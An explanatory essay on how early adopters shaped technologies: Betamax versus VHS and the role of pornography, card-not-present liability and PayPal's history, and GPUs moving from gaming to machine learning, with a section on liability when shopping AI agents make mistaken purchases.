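The contest between two home videocassette formats, Sony's Betamax (Beta) and VHS, is about as famous as the QWERTY keyboard and much better documented. A tape in one format would not play on a machine made for the other. Beta came first but VHS won, and many people believe pornography made the difference. If so, a small group of early customers with an unusual need chose the machine that most households later owned.

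Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom (1992), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics*, reconstructed the contest between Betamax and VHS from production figures, company product lists and trade reports. Sony launched Betamax in Japan in the spring of 1975 and in the United States in February 1976. The Victor Company of Japan (JVC) brought out VHS in October 1976. Beta made up 58% of all the Beta and VHS machines produced by the end of 1977. VHS took 60% of production in 1978, and by 1984 it was outselling Beta about four to one.

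| Year | Beta machines produced | VHS machines produced | VHS share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1976 | 175,000 | 110,000 | 39% |
| 1977 | 424,000 | 339,000 | 44% |
| 1978 | 594,000 | 878,000 | 60% |
| 1980 | 1,489,000 | 2,922,000 | 66% |
| 1982 | 3,717,000 | 9,417,000 | 72% |
| 1984 | 6,042,000 | 23,464,000 | 80% |
| 1986 | 1,106,000 | 29,553,000 | 96% |

Beta's makers produced ten times as many machines in 1984 as in 1978, but the market grew faster. Beta production then collapsed, and in 1988 Sony began making VHS recorders itself, according to a teaching case from NYU Stern.

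### Football and the length of a tape

The first Betamax cassettes held one hour. Hall (2026), in *Adult movies were not the reason Betamax really lost the video wars*, suspects that Sony carried this limit over from U-Matic, an earlier, larger cassette recorder sold to schools and small broadcasters. An hour was plenty for a news report or a short interview. Hall cites no design document, and Sony also wanted a small cassette, which left less room for tape. If Hall is right, the limit was a default from an earlier market that lasted less than two years in the home product.

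Households wanted to record television. In early 1974 RCA, one of the two leading American sellers of colour televisions, gave 200 of its own recorders to customers as a trial. It concluded that a recorder would need at least two hours of recording time to sell. When Sony demonstrated the one-hour Betamax that September, RCA abandoned its own design but declined to sell Sony's. Matsushita, which owned the Panasonic brand and was JVC's parent company, also doubted that an hour was enough. JVC's engineers were already designing VHS to record for two hours, and these reactions made them more committed to that target.

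In February 1977, while negotiating to buy recorders from Matsushita, RCA asked for one that "could record a football game", which meant at least three hours. Matsushita assigned 70 engineers, and within two months they had reached four hours by halving the width of each recorded track and slowing the tape. JVC's staff refused to collaborate, calling the change a "bastardization" of VHS because it made the picture worse. JVC did not sell such a machine under its own name until 1979.

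The evidence that American football shaped VHS is therefore stronger than the evidence that pornography did. But RCA was a distributor, and from the start it was predicting what a mass market would buy. Demand from the few people who already owned recorders would be stronger evidence that a first market shaped the technology.

Playing time alone does not explain the result either. Sony matched JVC's two hours within five months, though it had no rival to Matsushita's four-hour machine until March 1979, when it introduced one that ran for four and a half. Cusumano and colleagues give more weight to alliances and factories. Sony wanted partners that could build Beta machines for themselves, and it turned Hitachi away in 1975. JVC supplied finished machines for other firms to sell under their own names, and let those firms help develop the format. Japan's trade ministry tried and failed to arrange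 a common standard in mid-1976. By 1978 the VHS makers could build 126,000 machines a month and the Beta makers 65,000.

The effect of a tape long enough to record football is hard to separate from the effect of manufacturing scale, because RCA's order brought both the longer tape and a huge outlet for Matsushita's machines. Four other American brands joined the VHS group in 1977 because they thought the format RCA backed would probably dominate. RCA also undercut Sony's prices that August. Zenith, the other leading television brand, was paying Sony $100 more for each Beta machine than RCA paid Matsushita for each VHS machine.

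### Pornography and the early market

There is fair evidence that pornography helped to keep home video in business while the machines were expensive, but poor evidence that it made VHS win. People who credit pornography with the outcome often treat these claims as one.

The historian Jonathan Coopersmith, the main source on the early market, argues in *Pornography, videotape and the Internet* (2000) that pornography stimulated interest in new media such as videotape while they were still expensive, and mattered less as those media matured. By his figures, reported in American Heritage's *When Sex Drives Technological Innovation* (2025), more than half of the recorded tapes sold in the first few years were X-rated, but by the mid-1980s less than a quarter were. The writer Patchen Barss goes further. In a book quoted in Digital Trends' *Does porn still have the power to push new tech*, he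 argues that buyers of pornography paid so much for machines and tapes that they kept manufacturers and shops viable when less than 1% of American households had a recorder.

Coopersmith's percentages, however, cover only recorded tapes. Cusumano and colleagues report that three quarters of American owners in the late 1970s had no recorded tapes, so at most a quarter can have bought an X-rated one. In 1983, several years after rental began, 40% of owners still never used recorded tapes and only 8% called them important.

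Some owners may have been too embarrassed to tell an interviewer what they watched, but tape sales, which don't depend on their answers, support the same conclusion. Waterman's *Prerecorded Home Video and the Distribution of Theatrical Feature Films* reports that American dealers received 10 million blank cassettes and 2.6 million recorded ones in 1979. If half of the recorded tapes were X-rated, they made up about one in ten of all cassettes. People no doubt copied some pornography onto blank tapes, but surveys consistently found that they used their recorders mainly for television programmes.

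Pornography probably did more for the first video shops, which needed something to sell, than for the makers of recorders. It is unclear how much else the shops had. According to American Heritage, X-rated tapes reached shops in 1977, a year before regular Hollywood releases. But Davis (2023), in *Video Rental Outlets Gain Popularity*, reports that the distributor Andre Blay licensed 50 films from Twentieth Century-Fox in July 1977, including *The Sound of Music*. Blay had sold 40,000 cassettes by March 1978.

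The two accounts may refer to different things, since Blay's club sold by mail and Fox entered the business only when it bought Blay out at the end of 1978. X-rated tapes may well have come first, and Davis also mentions underground networks that supplied them from when the first recorders went on sale. Even so, they probably preceded studio films by only a few months, at least for anyone willing to order by post.

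### Pornography and the choice of format

Pornography could have favoured VHS only if it was better or easier to find on VHS than on Beta. Independent companies could copy whatever they liked onto Beta cassettes, and they sold X-rated films in that format. Sony is usually said to have banned such material, but Barss found that its policy covered only what Sony produced itself. Hall thinks the policy applied to Sony's service for copying tapes in bulk.

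Hall doesn't count the X-rated titles in each format, so VHS may have had somewhat more. VHS tapes ran longer and cost less to mass-produce, which appealed to makers of pornography as it did to everyone else.

The order of events also fits poorly with the popular story. Matsushita adopted VHS in January 1977 and by the end of March had agreed to supply RCA with four-hour machines, when hardly any market existed for recorded tapes of any kind. VHS also won in countries with quite different laws on pornography, taking 75% of recorder sales in the United States, 74% in Britain and 70% in Japan in 1983.

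By 1978, VHS had about twice Beta's production capacity and more brands behind it, which is enough to explain its lead without pornography. A small group can still tip a close race, as in Arthur's model.

In a later contest, the adult industry reportedly preferred the format that lost. Two high-definition discs, Blu-ray and HD DVD, competed in the 2000s to succeed the DVD. Adult film-makers accused Sony, which had developed Blu-ray, of obstructing them, and were reportedly moving to HD DVD. Sony denied obstructing them, according to InformationWeek's *Sony Denies Preventing Adult Content On Blu-Ray*. Many people therefore expected HD DVD to win, according to Digital Trends, but Blu-ray won. This counts against the general rule that pornographers pick the winner, but it is weak evidence about the 1970s because viewers could get pornography online by the time of the Blu-ray contest.

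### Rental shops

Recorded films became important to most recorder owners only when they could rent them. In the early 1980s a film usually cost $25 to $80 to buy but $1 to $5 to rent, and Waterman reports that rentals made up 80% to 99% of shops' transactions. American copyright law allowed a shop that had bought a tape to rent it out without paying the studio again. Sales and rentals doubled every year from 1982 to 1986. By 1985, 30% of American homes had a recorder, five years earlier than most forecasters had expected.

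Rental helped the leading format because shops recovered the price of a tape faster when more of their customers could play it. Suppose that 80 of a small shop's customers own VHS machines and 20 own Beta, and that one customer in 20 rents a particular film each month. The VHS copy goes out four times a month and the Beta copy once. At $3 a rental, a $50 tape pays for itself in a little over four months on VHS, but takes about 17 on Beta. The shop therefore buys fewer Beta tapes. New customers see the smaller Beta selection and buy VHS machines, which makes Beta tapes an even worse purchase for the shop.

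VHS had this advantage before the boom began. In 1978 RCA made a deal with Blay's company, Magnetic Video, to include two free recorded tapes with every recorder. Magnetic Video soon found that most of its growth came from VHS, and expanded until it could copy 2.4 VHS tapes for every Beta tape. In Britain, where many households rented their televisions, the leading rental firms had ties with JVC and Hitachi and promoted VHS tapes along with the machines. One estimate put VHS at 70% to 90% of American tape dealers' revenue by 1980.

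Cusumano and colleagues conclude that VHS would probably have won even without the rental shops. Without them, Beta might have survived as a second format for people who cared about recording quality. Rental made that much harder, because even enthusiasts who liked Sony's machines would have trouble finding films for them.

Pornography's share of the recorded-tape business shrank as the business grew. By Waterman's figures, adult films made up only 14% of wholesale volume in 1983. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported a trade survey in which 77% of video shops still stocked them at the end of 1986, down from 83% in 1985. But Blockbuster, which became the largest chain, refused to carry them. The early buyers of recorded tapes had helped to establish the shops, but they did not determine what most later customers would find there.

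### Could Sony have won?

Ohashi (2003), in *The Role of Network Effects in the US VCR Market, 1978–1986*, used American sales data to estimate how buyers' choices depended on the number of machines already sold in each format, as well as on prices and features. Ohashi then used the estimates to simulate a more aggressive start by Sony, and found that Beta would probably have dominated the market in 1985.

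An anonymous summary of the research, *Case study* (2018), adds that Sony would have had to accept losses on its machines sometime between 1978 and 1981. By the same account, network effects were small until rental grew, and the contest was nearly over by 1981 or 1982.

Sangin Park's *Quantitative Analysis of Network Externalities in Competing Technologies* (2004) models both buyers' choices and producers' prices from 1981 to 1988, when VHS was already well ahead. Park attributes at least 70% to 87% of VHS's relative sales, measured on a logarithmic scale, to its network advantage, depending on the year.

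Park (2004), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization*, finds no "irreversible critical mass", a VHS lead so large that Sony could not have overcome it. Sony needed an advantage big enough to outweigh both the VHS machines already in use and buyers' expectations of more to come. It made special efforts to sell Beta in 1983 and 1987, but each only interrupted the decline. Simulations in Park (2003), in *Strategic maneuvering and standardization in the presence of network externalities*, suggest that Sony could have reversed the decline if it had pushed as hard from 1983 onwards as it did in 1987.

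The two economists agree that Sony could have won, and differ mainly on how late it could have started. That is partly because Ohashi modelled a change in Sony's behaviour while the race was still fairly close. Park's data begin after that, so Park could only simulate what it would have taken for Sony to recover.

Their treatment of expectations probably matters too. Past sales can't be undone, so if buyers care mainly about how many machines are already in use, a format that falls far behind has little hope. Park found that in the early 1980s the network advantage of VHS came mainly from its expected growth. Sony might have changed that expectation by selling heavily for several years. By 1987 VHS had 98% of production, and buyers had no reason to take one good year for Beta as a sign of future growth.

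Both sets of results are less certain than the precise dates suggest. *Measuring Network Effects in a Dynamic Environment* (Gowrisankaran, Park and Rysman, 2014; a different Park) criticises earlier work of this kind, including both economists' studies. Such models typically leave out a household's option to wait for a cheaper recorder. Sales of machines and tapes would also both have risen over time even if neither caused the other, which makes network effects easy to overestimate.

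Lower prices alone also could not have kept Beta ahead. Even at full capacity throughout 1978, all the Beta makers together could have produced only about 780,000 machines, fewer than the 878,000 VHS machines produced that year. Sony or its partners would have needed more factories, and Sony would have had to commit to them before it knew how large the market would become. Matsushita, which had more than twice Sony's capacity, could have cut its prices in reply.

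### VHS and the three tests

Long playing time passes the origin test. RCA's trial and its football request are direct evidence that makers designed recorders for people who wanted to tape television. Cusumano and colleagues describe no comparable request on behalf of people who wanted pornography. The overall victory of VHS passes only in part, because it owed at least as much to JVC's alliances and Matsushita's factories as to any customer's needs.

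VHS does not clearly pass the divergence test. Early owners mostly recorded television, while later ones increasingly rented films, but the format served both groups well. Most films fit on a two-hour tape, so renters did not have to use the slower speed that JVC's staff disliked. They also lost little by not having Beta. Hall puts Beta's sharpness at about 250 distinguishable lines across the picture, against 240 for VHS, and Beta lost that advantage when Sony slowed the tape to reach two hours.

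VHS passes the persistence test, because it still dominated after tens of millions of new owners had arrived, and Beta machines were on sale for most of that time. The first owners' need to record, which had shaped the format, did not last as well. In the early 1980s recorders outsold videodisc players by more than ten to one despite costing more, which Waterman attributes to their ability to record. By the time DVD players went on sale in the United States in 1997, households were used to buying and renting films, and they went on to replace their VHS recorders with DVD players, most of which could not record.

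## Online payments: mail order, auctions, adult sites and gambling

A merchant who dislikes a card rule cannot switch away from it as households could switch from VHS to DVD, because Visa, Mastercard and a few smaller networks write the rules and most online customers pay with their cards. Some of those rules, and some common habits of online payment, began with catalogue companies, auction sellers, and pornography and gambling websites, before online shopping became common.

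### A disputed purchase of $100

A card payment involves two banks. The issuing bank gives the customer the card, and the merchant's bank collects the money for the merchant. If the customer disputes a payment, the issuing bank may use a chargeback to take the money back through the merchant's bank.

Suppose a thief uses someone's credit card to buy headphones that cost the seller $70 and sell for $100. The cardholder complains and gets the whole $100 back, because American law caps a cardholder's loss from fraud at $50 and the card networks' policies waive even that. The thief is gone, so either the bank or the seller must bear the loss.

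If the thief used the card in a shop, the issuing bank usually pays. According to Douglass's *An examination of the fraud liability shift in consumer card-based payment systems* (2009), the shop only had to show that the card was present and produce a signed receipt. It then kept the $100, including its $30 profit before card fees.

If the thief typed the card number into a website, the bank charges the $100 back to the seller. The seller loses the $70 headphones and owes a penalty, which was typically $15 to $30 around 2004, according to American Banker's *Relief for the Chargeback Blues*. With a $20 penalty, the seller loses $90, the profit on three honest sales.

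The seller can contest the chargeback, but Douglass found that it would generally win only if it had checked the buyer's billing address, sent the goods there and kept proof that they arrived. These conditions suit a catalogue company, which ships everything it sells, but a website that sells downloads can't meet them because it has no parcel to track.

Internet merchants also inherited the higher fee that catalogue companies paid on each sale, according to Digital Transactions. A Visa executive told American Banker that online sales lacked a "proxy for the signature" that ties a customer to a purchase in a shop. The lack of a proxy explains why remote sales are risky, but not why the merchant should pay for the risk instead of the bank.

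Levitin (2011), in *Private Disordering*, gives a less flattering explanation. The most powerful party in a card system writes the rules, and it often places losses on the party least likely to leave, even if that party can do little to prevent fraud. A web shop that stopped taking cards would lose most of its customers. Online merchants can do something about fraud, though, because they know what the buyer ordered and where the parcel is going, which the bank usually doesn't.

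Estimates of what fraud and chargebacks cost online merchants vary widely. Furletti (2005), in *The Laws, Regulations, and Industry Practices That Protect Consumers*, reports that internet and catalogue merchants lost nearly $2 billion to fraud in 2004, or 1.8% of online sales, while issuing banks lost about $1 billion, or 0.05% of card volume. Visa's figures from about the same time show a much smaller gap, with chargebacks of 25 to 30 cents per $100 online and 7 to 8 cents in shops. The 1.8% estimate comes from a survey of merchants and includes refunds they gave without waiting for a chargeback. Furletti notes that some people in the card industry doubted it.

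The networks can move liability when they want to. American issuing banks were generally liable for fraud in shops until October 2015, as Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas describe. Since then, a shop without a chip reader has borne the loss when someone pays there with a counterfeit copy of a chip card. The networks made this change to get shops to buy the readers. Levitin's later article, *Pandora's Digital Box* (2018), predicts that chips will push fraud towards online sales, where merchants were already liable.

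### Verified by Visa and 3-D Secure

In the early 2000s Visa and Mastercard offered online merchants a way to avoid this liability. Under Verified by Visa and MasterCard SecureCode, the cardholder typed a password into a window connected to the issuing bank. If the cardholder later disputed the payment as fraud, the bank bore the loss. Both schemes ran on 3-D Secure, the identity check now common in Europe.

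By early 2005 Visa had enrolled fewer than 1% of its American consumer cards in the password scheme, according to Furletti, although most issuing banks offered it. Cardholders already paid nothing for fraud, so a password only added a step. Issuing banks stood to annoy their customers and take over losses that merchants were bearing. Douglass adds that merchants angered customers by trying to make them enrol.

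Furletti illustrates the problem with a hypothetical system that would cost issuing banks a one-time $1 billion and permanently cut internet fraud by 80%. Based on merchants' estimated losses, the savings would cover that cost within about a year. But the banks would have little reason to build it, because nearly all the savings would go to merchants, and thousands of merchants would struggle to organise to pay the banks for it.

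Visa dealt with the shortage of enrolled cardholders by protecting any merchant that joined, even when the customer had not. It reported that chargebacks at four large merchants then fell from 200 a month to fewer than 20 during 2003. This is poor evidence that the scheme reduced fraud, because Visa had just stopped banks from charging back many disputed sales. Chargebacks would have fallen even if the amount of fraud had stayed the same.

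*Risk and Privacy Implications of Consumer Payment Innovation in the Connected Age* (Anderson, 2012) describes the same scheme as perhaps the most successful authentication system ever, despite its poor design. Anderson, a British security researcher, attributes its success to the incentives for merchants, who got lower fees and protection from fraud claims. In many countries, banks then passed the losses to cardholders, arguing that anyone whose password a thief had used must have been careless. American law protects even careless debit-card holders. This may help explain why Douglass's account differs from Anderson's, since a bank that can blame the customer has less to lose from taking over the merchant's liability.

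The European Union's second Payment Services Directive made identity checks compulsory for most online card payments. Customers must prove who they are in two ways, such as with a phone they own and a fingerprint. The rule took effect in September 2019, though regulators gave card payments more time. A merchant or merchant's bank that fails to support the check must compensate the customer's bank for any resulting fraud. The merchant's bank can skip the check for some small or low-risk payments, but is then generally liable for fraud. A newer version of 3-D Secure let customers approve payments in a banking app and let banks approve low-risk payments without asking the customer anything.

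The card-not-present rule, which makes merchants liable for remote sales, passes the origin test because the networks wrote it for mail and telephone orders, although it met the banks' need for protection more than any need of the merchants. It partly passes the divergence test, because a seller of downloads differs from a catalogue company, but a web shop that posts parcels is much like one. It passes the persistence test in the United States, where it remains in place although web merchants have wanted to change it for decades. In Europe, legislators weakened the rule by making an optional exception to it the normal way to pay.

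### PayPal and the auction seller

Amateur sellers on the auction site eBay had trouble accepting cards at all. In mid-2002, buyers still used cheques or money orders to pay for 60% of the merchandise sold there, the Associated Press reported (Bergstein, 2002), and sellers could wait two weeks for the money to clear. PayPal took the card payment and passed the money on to the seller. Its contracts made it responsible for chargebacks unless it had the cardholder's physical signature, which it could hardly get online, so it was in the same position as a mail-order merchant.

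Auctions made up 66.9% of PayPal's payment volume in 2001, according to the company's annual report (*Form 10-K*, 2002). PayPal estimated that 71% of eBay auctions accepted its service at the end of 2001, while 25% accepted eBay's own payment service.

PayPal identified each account by an email address, which an auction seller could give to a stranger without revealing bank details. The seller also never saw the buyer's card number. But PayPal used email addresses before it had an auction business. It launched in October 1999 as a free way for people to pay each other, starting with its 24 employees and their friends.

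PayPal recruited new users through the payments themselves. A user could send money to someone without an account, who then got an email with a link for opening one and claiming the money. A buyer could therefore bring in a seller who had never heard of PayPal. The number of users rose from 12,000 to 2.2 million in the first half of 2000, but PayPal was also paying bonuses of $5 to $10 for new accounts and referrals, which makes the effect of the emails hard to isolate.

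The fees are more closely tied to sellers. PayPal began charging recipients with business accounts in June 2000, after noticing that many payments went to businesses. The share of payment volume going to these accounts rose from under 1% that quarter to 85% in the first quarter of 2001. But charging sellers was already an established practice, since card networks collected their fees from merchants.

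PayPal also needed people to pay from their bank accounts, because card payments were expensive. On a $50 sale, a small seller paid PayPal $1.75. If the buyer used a card, PayPal spent about $1.10 of that on card fees and had 65 cents left to cover fraud and other costs, whereas a bank transfer cost it 3 cents and left $1.72. To confirm that a customer owned a bank account, PayPal made two deposits of between 1 and 99 cents and asked the customer to enter the amounts. The customer then became "verified", which also reassured trading partners who had never met them.

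Other American firms that needed to confirm a customer's bank account also adopted the small deposits, and in 2022 the body that governs American bank transfers wrote common rules for the deposits. It also became common to direct a payment using a phone number or email address that people already knew. Anderson describes Pingit, a British service from the early 2010s that used mobile phone numbers, and the American bank network Zelle accepts both.

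All these features pass the persistence test, but auctions better explain why they survived than why they were introduced. The fees come closest to passing the origin test, because PayPal introduced business accounts after seeing who was using the service. None clearly passes the divergence test. An office worker repaying a friend for lunch benefits from a memorable address as much as an auction seller does. PayPal's non-auction business was already growing faster than its auction business in the last quarter of 2001 (43% against 24%), so the service evidently suited many other customers too.

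### Gambling, pornography and high-risk merchants

PayPal treated gambling sites differently from its other customers. Most of the 569 accounts it classed as higher-risk at the end of 2001 belonged to gambling sites or their suppliers. PayPal checked their owners, finances and licences, charged them 3.4% to 3.9% plus 30 cents a payment, and usually held back 10% to 15% of their incoming money to cover future chargebacks. PayPal reported that customers had not disputed payments to these merchants at a materially higher rate than other payments. The screening may have kept disputes down, or PayPal may have overestimated the risk.

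When eBay agreed to buy PayPal in July 2002, it said it would end PayPal's gambling business because it was unclear whether online betting was legal. Bergstein reported that gambling then brought in nearly 8% of PayPal's revenue and might have reached 15% in 2003. PayPal stopped serving this profitable group of early customers soon after eBay took control. It later returned to licensed gambling in some countries, but as a separate, restricted service.

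The dates don't support the popular story that adult sites invented online payment. One of the first encrypted card purchases on the web, in August 1994, was of an album by the singer Sting. The browser company Netscape developed the encryption that web shops came to rely on, and the card rules came from mail order.

Adult sites helped build a business in online subscriptions when few people would pay for anything else on a web page. Billing companies such as CCBill collected card payments for large numbers of small adult sites, much as PayPal did for auction sellers. Adult sites' role in PayPal's growth is harder to establish. PayPal added subscriptions in the third quarter of 2001 and told investors that the feature might attract adult sites, which it neither sought nor banned. Subscriptions made up only 0.1% of its payment volume in the second half of that year, but adult sites could also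 have used its ordinary payments, and PayPal did not track those sites separately.

The card rules exposed adult sites to chargebacks. The sites shipped nothing, so they had no proof of delivery. Some offered cheap trials that turned into monthly charges, and a customer whose spouse found the bill had an obvious reason to deny the purchase. A Mastercard executive told American Banker that cardholders denied making the purchase in over 70% of online chargebacks. That figure includes both theft victims and people who were lying or had forgotten, and the merchant usually could not tell them apart.

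In 2002 Visa introduced special rules for internet merchants in high-risk trades, including pornography. Banks had to register these merchants and charge them extra fees, and the rules also covered the billing companies that handled cards for smaller sites. American Express had already stopped serving adult websites in 2000, and PayPal dropped most of them in 2003. The card networks also monitor merchants in any trade if their chargebacks exceed set limits. According to the *Chargebacks & Disputes FAQ* from Verifi, which Visa owns, these merchants may face additional fees and penalties.

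Over time the card networks added rules about content. In 2021 Mastercard began to require banks to confirm that adult sites check the age, identity and consent of the people shown. This rule may protect people from serious harm, but it has little to do with disputed charges.

In July 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, urged payment companies to stop serving the game shops Steam and itch.io because they sold games depicting rape and incest. Valve, which owns Steam, removed many adult games and banned content that broke the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks. The smaller itch.io hid all its adult works from search, including free ones, which could not have caused a chargeback. It began restoring the free ones about a week later.

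Mastercard denied that it had evaluated any game or required restrictions on these shops. Valve replied that Mastercard had not contacted it directly, but that payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule against sales that might damage its brand. Both accounts can be true, because a network gives its rules to banks, which pass them to processors, which pass them to shops. Each firm in the chain risks losing its access to cards if it is too lenient, but loses little if it is too strict with a small seller.

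Special conditions for high-risk merchants pass the persistence test. They also pass the divergence test, since a game developer selling through Steam is quite different from a website that bills for trial subscriptions. The origin test is harder to apply, because the early customers provoked the rules instead of asking for them. The networks might also have restricted pornography to protect their reputations even if nobody had disputed a bill. The early adult sites probably explain the origin of the system of registration, fees and monitoring better than its use against particular games.

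### When an AI agent buys the wrong thing

AI agents that shop raise the question of who is liable again. If a customer tells an agent to buy red shoes for up to $100 and it buys blue ones, nobody has stolen the card, and the merchant has delivered what the agent ordered.

American law protects the shopper less here than in cases of theft. Douglass quotes the federal definition of unauthorised credit-card use, which covers purchases made without actual, implied or apparent authority that bring the cardholder no benefit. A customer who sent an agent to buy shoes gave it some authority, so a bank may argue that the blue pair does not count as fraud. The shopper's grounds for a dispute also depend on whether the agent used a credit or a debit card, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

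Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, is meant to settle such disputes with signed records. If the customer is present, the merchant signs a list of the goods and the final price, promising to supply them. The customer then checks and signs the list, usually with a key stored on their phone. The combined record is called a Cart Mandate. A separate Payment Mandate can show the card network and the issuing bank that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

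When the customer will not be present for a purchase, they sign an Intent Mandate in advance. It contains the agent's understanding of the request in ordinary words, and details such as which payment methods the agent may use and when the permission expires. A merchant who finds the request too vague can require the customer to come back and choose. The first version of the protocol focused on customers who are present and postponed full support for purchases in the customer's absence.

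If the customer approved a cart containing blue shoes, their signature is evidence against them. If the agent bought the shoes on its own, comparing the Intent Mandate with the order should reveal the mistake. The protocol leaves each payment network to decide who is liable, and recommends staying close to existing rules. In the great majority of cases, it would hold the user, merchant or issuing bank responsible, and the agent only when it got an important decision wrong. The blue shoes could arguably count as such a mistake, although Google's example is a fraudster taking over someone's agent.

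Google's protocol also reuses existing checks, including 3-D Secure, when a bank or merchant wants to confirm a purchase. In a post on the protocol, PayPal's developers suggest that companies could attach the signed records to the messages that card systems already exchange, so that banks would not have to change their systems. Reusing existing systems makes adoption cheaper, but it also puts agent purchases under liability rules that date from mail order.

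OpenAI and Stripe, a payments company, record consent differently. Their Agentic Commerce Protocol, introduced in September 2025, gives the merchant a payment token that works only for that merchant, up to a set amount and for a limited time. The merchant remains the seller and handles refunds, much as in an ordinary web sale. A $100 limit would stop the agent from spending $500 on shoes, but not from choosing the wrong colour.

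Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register with it and to verify and authenticate the user's instruction, according to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). The law firm thinks Visa's and Mastercard's rules and guidance are partly meant to slow adoption. Mastercard's Agent Pay also relies on registered agents and special payment tokens. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that both networks are working with the payments company Ant International on a shared way to identify agents. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) finds that many shoppers are reluctant to let an agent spend their money without a final approval.

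American Express has gone further and promised to cover mistaken purchases by registered agents on its network, according to Financial IT's *Chargebacks911 Warns AI Agents Are Creating a New Era of Dispute Risk*, a company announcement. American Express can do this more easily than Visa or Mastercard because it issues many of its own cards, so it doesn't have to persuade thousands of banks to accept the cost. The promise may also attract early users, much as fraud protection helped make people comfortable with cards.

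Elsewhere the question remains open. The head of merchant services at JPMorgan Chase told Payments Dive, "The rules here are not fully formed yet." US congressman Bill Foster raised the same worry about legal certainty in June 2026, in remarks published as the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026). That November, PYMNTS reported, an enforcement attorney from New York argued at a banking conference that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. That would depart from the card-not-present rule, under which a merchant can pay for a fraud that someone else was better placed to prevent.

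## Graphics chips: from video games to machine learning

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip designed to draw moving images quickly. Gamers were the first large market for GPUs, but machine-learning companies came to spend far more on them. Nvidia, the largest maker, sold mainly to gamers until the late 2010s and now sells mainly to AI data centres. This spending gave machine-learning companies much more influence over GPUs than web merchants had over the card rules they inherited, which they had little power to change.

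### What games needed and what they didn't

A 1,920 by 1,080 screen has about two million pixels. To redraw it 60 times a second, a GPU must calculate about 124 million colours every second, each of which may take hundreds of calculations. The calculations are much the same for every pixel, and few pixels depend on their neighbours' results, so a GPU can use many simple arithmetic units at the same time. A computer's main processor (CPU) has fewer, more elaborate units, which suit long sequences of varied instructions.

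Gamers also bought enough chips to keep prices low. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) puts the typical cost of developing a new chip at $30 million to $80 million. A cost of $50 million works out to $5,000 per buyer across 10,000 laboratories, but only $10 per buyer across five million gamers.

*A Survey of General-Purpose Computation on Graphics Hardware* (Owens, Luebke et al., 2007) compared games cards with a dual-core Intel processor. Nvidia's best card, which cost $378, could move data to and from its memory six times as fast as the Intel processor could. A similarly priced card from ATI did about nine times as much arithmetic per second as the processor. The gap was also growing. In 2005 Owens and colleagues had reported that graphics performance was multiplying by 1.7 to 2.3 each year, depending on the measure, against about 1.4 for CPUs. Over five years, those rates would multiply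 GPU performance by 14 to 64 and CPU performance by about 5.

Games didn't need several things that scientists relied on, including high precision. GPUs came to use single-precision numbers, which take up 32 bits and hold about seven decimal digits. In single precision, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format has no room for the last digit. Such rounding errors hardly affect the colour of a pixel, but they can badly distort a simulation that adds up millions of small changes. Scientists usually preferred double precision, which holds about 16 digits.

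Games also didn't need error-correcting memory, which repairs bits that flip by chance. A flipped bit might give one pixel the wrong colour for a sixtieth of a second, but in a weather model it could spoil a week's work. Games didn't need strict rounding rules either. These rules help different chips give the same answer down to the last digit. In the mid-2000s, researchers who ran simulations on gaming cards thought chipmakers were unlikely to add double precision soon, because gamers still drove chip development.

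### From shaders to CUDA

Nvidia sold the GeForce 256 (1999), a dedicated graphics processor, as the first GPU. Game developers wanted to create their own effects, such as light rippling on water, so later GPUs let them supply short programs called shaders. The chip ran a shader once for each pixel or each corner of a shape. According to the textbook appendix *Graphics and Computing GPUs*, programmable processors replaced the fixed circuits, but the basic sequence of drawing steps stayed the same.

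Scientists then found ways to write their calculations as shaders, as Dally, Keckler and Kirk (2021) recount in *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)*. To add two grids of a million temperatures each, a researcher could store each grid as an image and tell the GPU to draw a square of a million pixels. A shader would set each new pixel's colour to the sum of the matching pixels in the two images, so the finished picture would contain the answers.

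This was fast but awkward, because the researcher had to understand graphics programming. Ian Buck and several colleagues at Stanford University developed Brook, a programming language that hid the graphics details. Buck then joined Nvidia and worked on CUDA, which the company announced in November 2006 and released in 2007. CUDA let programmers write in a version of the common language C and run thousands of copies of a function at once, each on its own piece of data. Nvidia supported CUDA on games cards as well as professional ones, so a student could learn it on a card bought for games.

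Hooker cites researchers who used GPUs for neural networks as early as 2004, before CUDA launched. CUDA made that work much easier and opened it to people who knew nothing about shaders. Jon Peddie Research, a firm of graphics analysts, dates the GPU's start as an AI processor to CUDA's launch.

### AlexNet and the 3 GB card

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, in a competition to identify objects in photographs. Its five best guesses left out the right answer for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The result persuaded many researchers to take up neural networks.

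The three trained AlexNet on two GeForce GTX 580 games cards, which had cost about $500 each when new. Each card had 3 GB of memory, too little for the network they wanted, so they split it across the two. To limit traffic between the cards, they had the cards exchange results only at certain layers. Units in the third layer, for example, used results from both cards, while those in the fourth and fifth used only results from their own card. Training took five to six days.

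The division affected what the network learned. In the first layer, the units on one card responded mostly to edges and patterns regardless of colour, while those on the other responded mostly to colour. This happened in every training run. The divided network also made fewer mistakes than a single-card network with half as many units in most layers. That comparison shows the benefit of a larger network, but it doesn't measure how the division itself affected accuracy.

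Once cards had more memory, most researchers stopped dividing networks in this way. But in 2016 researchers divided the layers of ResNeXt, another image-recognition network, into separate groups. They did this to get better accuracy from the same amount of computation, rather than to work around a games card's memory limit.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker calls it a "hardware lottery" when an idea succeeds because it fits the chips and programming tools researchers already have, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by 1989, but the field took more than two decades to widely accept them.

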